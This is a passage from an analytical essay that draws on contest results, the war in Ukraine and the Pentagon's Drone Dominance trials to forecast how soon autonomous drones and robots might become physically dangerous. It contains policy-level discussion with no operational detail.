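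Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* cites Ukrainian officials who report that drones struck more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2025 and accounted for 80% of the people, vehicles and equipment that Ukraine's forces destroyed. A government at war has reasons to publish impressive numbers, but independent estimates are similar. According to *Engines of war*, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, attributes 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to short-range drones. People steer most of these drones, so the figures mainly show the effect of cheap remote control.

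Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS, 2026) reports a narrower count of 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres, a class that homes in on targets semi-autonomously. The count covers only strikes that analysts assessed, and it doesn't show how many would have succeeded without that guidance.

Ground robots are mostly at an earlier stage. They completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. But The Decoder points out that people steered the ground robots in a comparable operation in December 2024. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, wants humanoid-like robots at the front within six months and an assault without infantry within a year (Livingstone, 2026,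 *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*). The second goal suggests that he means something more ambitious than the operation Zelenskyy announced.

The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that in about mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without a human deciding to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine's government has not confirmed this and officially fields no such systems. The article adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the guided drones that CSIS and RSIS describe. Outsiders may never be able to check Kokhanovskyy's claim, because a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log.

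A person's approval can also become a formality. The Cipher Brief describes the problem of an operator who is given more targets than anyone could review, faster than a person can react. The operator would still officially make each decision, but the software's suggestion would determine most of them. The most useful evidence would be how often operators in Ukraine reject such suggestions, but there appear to be no public figures.

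### Was the 2025 drone race an "AlphaGo moment" for war?

Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Small Wars Journal), call the Delft drone's victory in Abu Dhabi an overlooked "AlphaGo moment", after the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. They argue that the victory crossed a "firebreak", with implications for armed drones around the world. Extending the race result to war depends on four premises.

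The drone was faster than the champion pilots it met, but the heats left its reliability in doubt. AlphaGo's wins were much more decisive, at 4–1 and 3–0. Minchan Kim beat another autonomous drone a month before Bunker and Bunker published their note. They call Delft's win the first of its kind, although Swift had beaten champions three years earlier. Davide Scaramuzza, who leads the Zurich group behind Swift, had already compared Swift to AlphaGo because it flew lines the champions had not thought possible (quoted on the blog Isegoria).

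Racing skill is partly useful in combat. Fast, precise flight without outside tracking would help a drone that has to dodge obstacles, and the Delft network is small enough to run on a cheap computer. But an attacking drone also has to find a target that may be moving or hidden, which the race didn't test. Christophe De Wagter of the Delft team, quoted in The Blaze, claimed only that racing is a good test of efficient, robust AI and could be a "springboard" for practical robots.

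**A shortage of skilled pilots holds armies back.** Isegoria quotes Ukrainian sources who say a pilot takes around a month to train. Software that replaced the pilot would save that time, but it would remove only one of the three to six people that CSIS says a typical strike involves. The jump in hit rates suggests that automation helps most in the last stretch of the flight. Flying that stretch is much easier than beating a champion around a racetrack, and drones were doing it without racing software.

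The weakest premise is that the race broke a barrier that had held until then. A month before the race, CSIS was describing AI that helped Ukrainian drones with navigation and targeting. If Kokhanovskyy's claim is true, drones had also killed without a human decision almost a year earlier. If it is false, the barrier to letting machines choose whom to kill may still be standing, and the race, which was flown around a set of gates, did nothing to remove it.

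The comparison with AlphaGo therefore fits drone flying better than drone combat. A stronger case for combat would need a realistic military trial in which a drone with racing software outperformed ordinary guided drones, and nobody appears to have published one.

### The Pentagon's Drone Dominance contests

The US military runs public contests for attack drones. Its Drone Dominance Program plans to spend $1 billion on more than 200,000 cheap drones by 2027. It chooses suppliers through four planned trials called Gauntlets, two of which had taken place by September 2026.

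| | Gauntlet 1, February–March 2026 | Gauntlet 2, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots in the main missions | Military operators with two hours' training | Military operators with four days' training |
| Conditions | Stationary targets, no test of jamming | Planned to include moving targets and jamming |
| Production | Part of the score | Pass or fail |
| Price per drone | Up to $5,000 | Targets of $5,500 and $4,500 |
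| Autonomy | Not required | Not required, but a likely advantage |
| First place | Skycutter | Perennial Autonomy at long range, Neros at close quarters |

In the first Gauntlet, the score combined performance in the missions, the operators' ratings and each company's capacity to produce drones. The programme doesn't appear to have published how it weighted them. Officials warned that a high-performance drone that was hard to operate "could score poorly" against a simpler one, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

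Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, won with 99.3 points. Neros, an American company founded by drone racers, came second with 87.5. A person steered Skycutter's drone through a fibre-optic cable, so the winner relied on a good connection to its pilot (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*). But Travis Metz, who runs the programme, said that many successful attacks had used automated guidance at the end (Zoldi, *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*).

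Metz expected autonomy or advanced communications to become "table stakes" in the second Gauntlet. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that a company had to deliver 120 drones two weeks before the event or face disqualification. But features such as automatic target recognition, or one person controlling several drones, were optional, though they could give an entry an advantage.

Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone in the second Gauntlet, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. All 11 types tested at long distance flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones had managed 10 kilometres in the first Gauntlet. Skycutter dropped to fourth at long range and missed the top five at close quarters. According to Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*,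 Neros advertises that its winning drone can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, the same division of labour as in Ukraine. The new ranking is consistent with autonomy having counted for more, but the missions, the training and the entrants had also changed.

The price limit has been firm but has not fallen so far. The planned orders for the second Gauntlet average about $5,040 per drone, almost exactly the ceiling for the first. Metz told the Senate in March that the goal was less than $2,000 by the final phase, according to DroneXL (2026). The Department of War later gave a target of about $3,000.

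Production has been the hardest part. By 25 August, the companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered from the first Gauntlet, or 60%, although all were due within four and a half months. The delay is due to a shortage of parts that meet the US military's restrictions on Chinese components, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026).

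These contests show that in 2026 the Pentagon was willing to buy drones with little autonomy, but only from companies that had a factory. The contests provide no evidence on whether learned control beats engineered control, because people flew the drones and the results don't show how each company built its guidance software.

### Are cheap, simple and numerous machines the dominant design?

At short range, the battlefield is close to the arena. Metz expects Ukraine to make five to six million small attack drones in 2026, according to Zoldi. In Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), Skycutter's co-founder Vincent Gardner said that SkyFall alone makes 123,000 a month. He also called many rival entries in the first Gauntlet "quite overengineered", a complaint robot combat builders would recognise. *Drone Wars*, from the British politician Tom Tugendhat's newsletter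 The Reset, attributes to Ukrainian commanders the lesson that "a thousand adequate drones matter more than ten perfect ones".

Sending many drones works less well against a distant, defended target. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports RUSI's finding that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-protected site, about 10 arrive, and their small payloads often do negligible damage. The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each, so a salvo costs $2 million to $12 million, or $200,000 to $1.2 million for each drone that gets through.

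Drones have not replaced other weapons. Russia still fires 10,000 to 15,000 artillery shells a day and Ukraine 3,000 to 4,000, according to the military analyst Michael Clarke, quoted by Forces News. Ukraine also uses around 400 types of drone, by CSIS's count, and the best choice changes as the enemy adapts. A layout can dominate a robot combat league for years because the rules stay the same, but in war the cheap attack drone is better described as a dominant approach whose design builders keep changing. Senator Jeanne Shaheen made a similar point when she noted that Gauntlets are six months apart, while Ukrainian producers told her they revise their drones in two weeks.

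Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that victory will require communications networks, data processing and industrial capacity as well as drones. Ukraine's Delta software, for example, combines reports from drones, satellites and other sensors into a shared picture of the battlefield. CSIS considers such software more important than the drones themselves and expects it eventually to select targets too. If so, the autonomy that matters most in a war might be in command-centre software, which a robot contest would not test.

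Drones can become more dangerous without generalist agents. Factories can make more of them, narrow guidance software can raise the share that hit, and better controls can let one person handle several at once. Each of these increases the harm a small group can do, even if the drones can only fly to a chosen target. Drones like these have already harmed civilians. A United Nations inquiry, cited in *Drone Wars*, concluded that Russian drone attacks along a 185-mile stretch of the Dnipro River were part of a coordinated effort to drive people from their homes, and called this a crime against humanity.

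## How should these results change forecasts of dangerous physical autonomy?

Given the contest results, forecasters should expect fast machines with a single narrow goal sooner than they otherwise would. The results are much weaker evidence about versatile machines that act alone. No public forecast appears to cover dangerous physical autonomy directly, so forecasters have to combine forecasts of its parts, such as running, handling objects and robot production, and check how accurate those forecasts have been.

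### Forecasts and how they turned out

The oldest is RoboCup's goal of beating the human world champions by 2050 under normal FIFA rules. The founders set it as a mission, so it is poor evidence of what they expected. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026) calls the remaining gap huge.

Surveys do ask what people expect. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report the answers of 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Around 30 people answered each of these questions about physical tasks:

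| Task | Even odds by | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Robots fold laundry, but there appears to be no public test against shop staff |
| Assemble any LEGO set with non-specialised hardware | Late 2024 | There appears to be no public demonstration |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | Early 2028 | A robot ran four times as far at a faster pace in April 2026 |

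So the researchers expected skilled manipulation too early and fast running slightly too late. Later surveys moved the date for the LEGO task back. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median answer was nine more years, so the task had come no closer in three years, though only 17 people answered. In 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016. Respondents gave robots even odds of managing the 5 km race within ten years, but lower odds of wiring a new house from a one-sentence request in that time.

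These dates are less precise than they look, because the wording of a question changes the answer. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked to name the year when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied it was 34 years away.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) checked the first survey after six and a half years. Ten of its 32 milestones had happened, about as many as the researchers had expected. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the forecasts were only slightly useful. Text and code had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and robotics more slowly.

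Forecasters still seem to underestimate AI progress in software. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected 14% accuracy on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems. In a later survey, experts expected AI to handle 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

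The same panel's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, but the definition covers only non-physical work, so the date is not a forecast for robots.

### The Beijing half marathons

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds (Flanders-China, *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing*). Operators guided the robots throughout the race.

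A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while navigating by itself. The human record was 57:20 (China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026)). At that pace, the robot would run 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, while the fastest people need almost 13. Nobody has staged the exact race in the survey, but the survey asked only whether it was feasible, so the milestone arrived about two years before the date the researchers gave in 2016.

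WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reports that only about 40% of the robots ran autonomously. A remotely controlled Honor robot finished first, in 48:19, but lost the title because the scoring favoured autonomy. The gap between it and the autonomous winner was about 4%, which suggests that autonomous robots are only slightly slower than remotely controlled ones on a course like this.

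Much of the gain came from the robot's body. An Honor engineer told PBS that the winner had legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system. An easier course doesn't explain the improvement, since China Daily (2026) reports that the organisers had added curves and slopes.

Sprinting improved quickly too. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) reports that the best humanoid time for 100 metres fell from over 12 seconds in 2025 to 8.64 in August 2026, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) describes another robot that beat Bolt's time that week but lost its balance just after the finish and crashed hard. These results should raise forecasts of how fast a legged machine can travel, but a runner on a cleared course doesn't have to use its hands, choose a goal or deal with anyone who wants to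 stop it.

### How many robots, and how soon?

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) uses an estimate of 10,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and a Morgan Stanley projection of about a billion by 2050. That requires growth of 58% a year for 25 years. For the United States, Morgan Stanley projects only 40,000 humanoids in 2030 and 62.7 million in 2050, with more than half of those arriving after 2044.

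Shorter-term forecasts have been both too high and too low. Tesla planned to build 5,000 humanoids in 2025, half the estimated world total for that year, but in September *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) still called the market "almost entirely hypothetical". State of AI predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off, but it roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025.

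The forecasting site Metaculus gives a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks will sell for under $20,000 by 2030. At that price, far more people could afford a capable robot. Total production matters less for danger than for jobs, because a harmful act might take only one robot, while replacing seven million workers would take a lot of them, as one professional forecaster points out in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*.

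### Why extrapolating drone speeds misleads

The top speeds in Bahnam and colleagues' history of autonomous drone racing look like a trend that a forecaster could extend:

| Year | Contest | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Academic race, Daejeon | 0.6 m/s |
| 2017 | Academic race, Vancouver | 0.7 m/s |
| 2018 | Academic race, Madrid | 2.0 m/s |
| 2019 | Academic race, Macau | 2.5 m/s |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot | 9.2 m/s |
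| 2022 | Swift, indoor hall | about 22 m/s |
| 2025 | Abu Dhabi | 28.2 m/s |

Suppose that someone in 2019 had used this method to predict 2025. Six years is twice the three years since 2016, so the forecast multiplies the 2019 speed by the square of the growth so far:

forecast for 2025 = speed in 2019 × (speed in 2019 ÷ speed in 2016)²

Starting from the academic race's top speed, growth was 4.2-fold (2.5 ÷ 0.6) and the forecast is 43 metres per second. Starting from AlphaPilot's, growth was 15-fold and the forecast is about 2,160 metres per second, six times the speed of sound. The actual speed was 28 metres per second. Both starting points were real top speeds from the same year, but AlphaPilot had different drones, a different course and a million-dollar prize.

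Extrapolating from the whole series still gives an implausible forecast. Speed grew by an average of 53% a year from 2016 to 2025, and at that rate it would reach 240 metres per second in 2030. In the Delft team's model of its drone, the motors reach about 490 revolutions a second, so the tips of its 13-centimetre propellers move at about 200 metres per second, which is slower than the forecast flight speed.

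The track sets a lower limit. A drone turning at speed v with sideways acceleration a follows a curve of radius

r = v² ÷ a

The Delft drone could produce thrust of up to seven times its weight, enough to accelerate sideways at about 68 metres per second squared in a level turn. At its top speed of 28.2 metres per second, its turning radius would be about 12 metres, so a U-turn would need about 23 metres of width, but the track was 18 metres wide. The drone could therefore reach top speed only where the course was fairly straight. Doubling its speed would make the turn four times as wide. Part of the rise in top speed from Swift's 22 metres per second to the Delft drone's 28 may reflect a longer track, since Swift's hall measured 30 metres by 30 and the Abu Dhabi track was 76 metres long.

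Comparing a machine with a good human on the same course is more informative. The best drones took almost twice as long as a professional in 2019 and matched champions by 2022. Lap times on a fixed track with the same drone are also useful. On the Split-S track, the best controllers since 2023 have all finished within about 0.05 seconds of one another, which suggests a limit much more strongly than the table of top speeds does.

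### What nine heats can tell a forecaster

In January 2026, Minchan Kim beat TII's drone by five heats to four. Let p be the drone's chance of winning any one heat. If the heats are independent, the probability of this score is

70 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁵

The 70 is the number of orders in which the first eight heats could have split four each. Kim's fifth win had to come in the ninth heat, because the match ends as soon as one side has five.

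A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the match. The best average estimate afterwards follows a simple rule:

(wins + 1) ÷ (heats + 2) = 5 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.45

The 90% range for the drone's probability of winning a single race is 0.22 to 0.70. On these numbers, there is a 38% chance that the drone was the better racer and about a 41% chance that it would win a second best-of-nine match.

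If the drone had won the last heat instead of clipping a gate, its estimated chance of winning any given heat would have been 55%, and the chance that it was the better racer would have been 62%. Journalists would have reported the opposite result, but a careful forecaster's estimate of the drone's chance of winning a heat would have moved by only nine percentage points. Narrowing the range around that estimate to five points either side would take about 270 heats.

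The uniform prior assumes the forecaster knows nothing about the racers. Someone who had seen Kim and the TII drone fly earlier laps would start with a narrower range, and nine heats would change that person's estimate even less. The heats also probably weren't independent, because Kim could change tactics between them.

### How long from simulator to routine use?

The dates for learned control in each family of contest give a rough guide to the delays:

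| Skill | Strong result in simulation | Worked on a real machine | Won an independent contest | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | By 2018 | 2018 | 2021 | No clear date |
| Drone racing | By 2022 | 2022 | 2025 | Not yet |
| Humanoid soccer movement | By 2023 | 2023 | 2026 | 2026, within RoboCup |
| Air combat | 2020 | 2023 | None public | Not yet |
| Car racing | 2022 | 2025, on a model car | None known | Not yet |

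Moving from simulation to a real machine took anywhere from almost no time to three years. Moving from a real machine to an independent contest took about three years in all three completed cases. The time to reach routine use varies most. Soccer teams adopted learned walking almost at once because a manufacturer supplied it with the robot. Driverless cars, which had to be safe among the public, took more than a decade to get from the Urban Challenge to carrying paying passengers.

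The three-year figure is too short because it leaves out the two skills that have not yet succeeded. Learned air combat has gone about three years since the live dogfights without a success, and learned car racing about one. Adding those four years to the nine from the completed cases gives three successes in 13 years, or one per 4.3 years. This assumes a constant chance of success each year, which five cases are too few to confirm.

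Famous cases bias the estimate in other ways. Projects that never worked on a real machine don't appear in the table, and organisers tend to hold contests in tasks that look nearly possible. Both make progress seem faster than it is for a typical skill. Secrecy and publication delays make it seem slower. An air force may already have had its independent win. The Delft team's journal paper came out 18 months after its win, so a forecaster who reads only journals is always somewhat behind.

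### The argument that general physical danger is far off

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Every clear win over champions or strong engineered rivals has come from a system built for one kind of contest.
2. A machine that pursues a harmful goal in unprepared settings would have to be general.
3. General robot models are still unreliable, and improving them depends on data that people have yet to collect.
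4. New technology takes decades to spread.

The first premise fits the public record. The nearest exception is Galbot's medals in Beijing, which it won for housework and shop work against mostly teleoperated robots. The third premise is also reasonable for now. According to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), the pace of robotics depends on high-quality training data and on combining it with foundation models and simulation. But forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast general models improve at software, and some of that improvement has already carried over to programming robots.

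The fourth premise is a better guide to economic change than to physical danger. Brooks argues that technologies such as electricity and container shipping each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. That is a good reason to doubt that humanoids will soon replace most manual workers, but a group could use one to hurt people before humanoids are common or have reshaped the economy.

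The best objection is to the second premise. A dangerous machine needs to recognise and reach its target in many places, but it doesn't need unrelated skills such as folding laundry or playing tennis. The German drones that found a person matching a description in a wooded area in 2026 had some of that breadth without being generalists. However, they flew inside an air base, and nobody was shooting at them. The original argument is therefore strongest where a capable opponent is trying to stop the machine.

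### The argument that narrow machines are the nearer danger

The opposite case also has four premises, and they vary in strength.

1. *Narrow machines already do great harm.* This is true in Ukraine, although a person normally still picks the target.
2. *General AI can now build narrow controllers quickly.* This is partly true. Coding agents have written fast humanoid controllers in simulation, but none that could withstand hard pushes.
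3. *The other ingredients are cheap.* This is increasingly true. Bahnam and colleagues note that a network like theirs runs comfortably on a microcontroller and could bring optimal control to "the smallest and cheapest robots". They expect military uses but hope that most will be civilian.
4. *People with little expertise will therefore soon be able to build machines that find and attack targets alone.* This doesn't follow unless the controller was the main obstacle.

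In the contests it often wasn't. For example, sensor and camera faults caused much of the Delft team's trouble. Aaesha Al Shehhi of TII told Dajani that her team trains its models with disturbances, but that in real races "you only discover the problems after the flight". The best reply to this argument is that physical testing limits how fast development can go, and a language model can't speed up a test flight.

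That reply is strong for a group that needs a machine to work the first time, but weaker for one that can tolerate failures. If each cheap drone has a 20% chance of reaching its target, ten drones have an 89% chance that at least one does, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, since one bug in shared software could stop all ten. Agents have also begun to run physical tests themselves, on several robot arms at once.

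The second argument is the better guide to the next few years because it requires less, while the first is the better guide to machines that could operate almost anywhere against people who resist. Forecasters should give separate dates for the two, since a single date would be too late for the less demanding capability and too early for the more general one.

### Which observations should change a forecast?

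Forecasters should update on a result according to how much more likely it would be if dangerous autonomy were close than if it were far off. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a dangerous machine will appear within some period. A result that is three times as likely if the machine is close raises the odds to 3 to 4 and the chance to 43%. A result that is only 1.1 times as likely raises the chance to 22%. These numbers are invented, but most contest news is closer to the second case.

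| Observation | Effect on the forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone flies at champion speed through a course that nobody has mapped for it | Much sooner | It would no longer need the main thing that contests supply |
| An entry built mainly by AI agents beats expert teams on real hardware | Much sooner for narrow machines | Expertise would stop being a barrier |
| One general model beats specialists in a contest with physical contact | Much sooner for versatile machines | No general model has done this yet |
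| An autonomous machine keeps winning after rivals have practised against it for weeks | Sooner | Adaptive opponents are a major remaining weakness |
| A machine sets another speed record on a mapped course or a running track | Almost none | Better hardware and a known course can explain it |
| A robot injures a bystander by accident | Almost none | The Next Web reports that this has already happened, and an accident isn't the pursuit of a goal |
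| General models stop improving at unfamiliar tasks despite much more robot data | Later for versatile machines | More data would then not be enough |
| Skilled people keep finding a winning trick against each new system within days | Later where opponents resist | Retraining would not be producing robust machines |
| Humanoid production falls far behind the forecasts | Later for humanoids only | Drones don't depend on it |

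The details of a contest determine which row a result belongs in. The AI Grand Prix rules let finalists practise on the actual course, so a very fast lap in the final would fit the first row less well than it appears to. The same lap in the semi-final would have been much stronger evidence, because the teams didn't know exactly where the gates would be.
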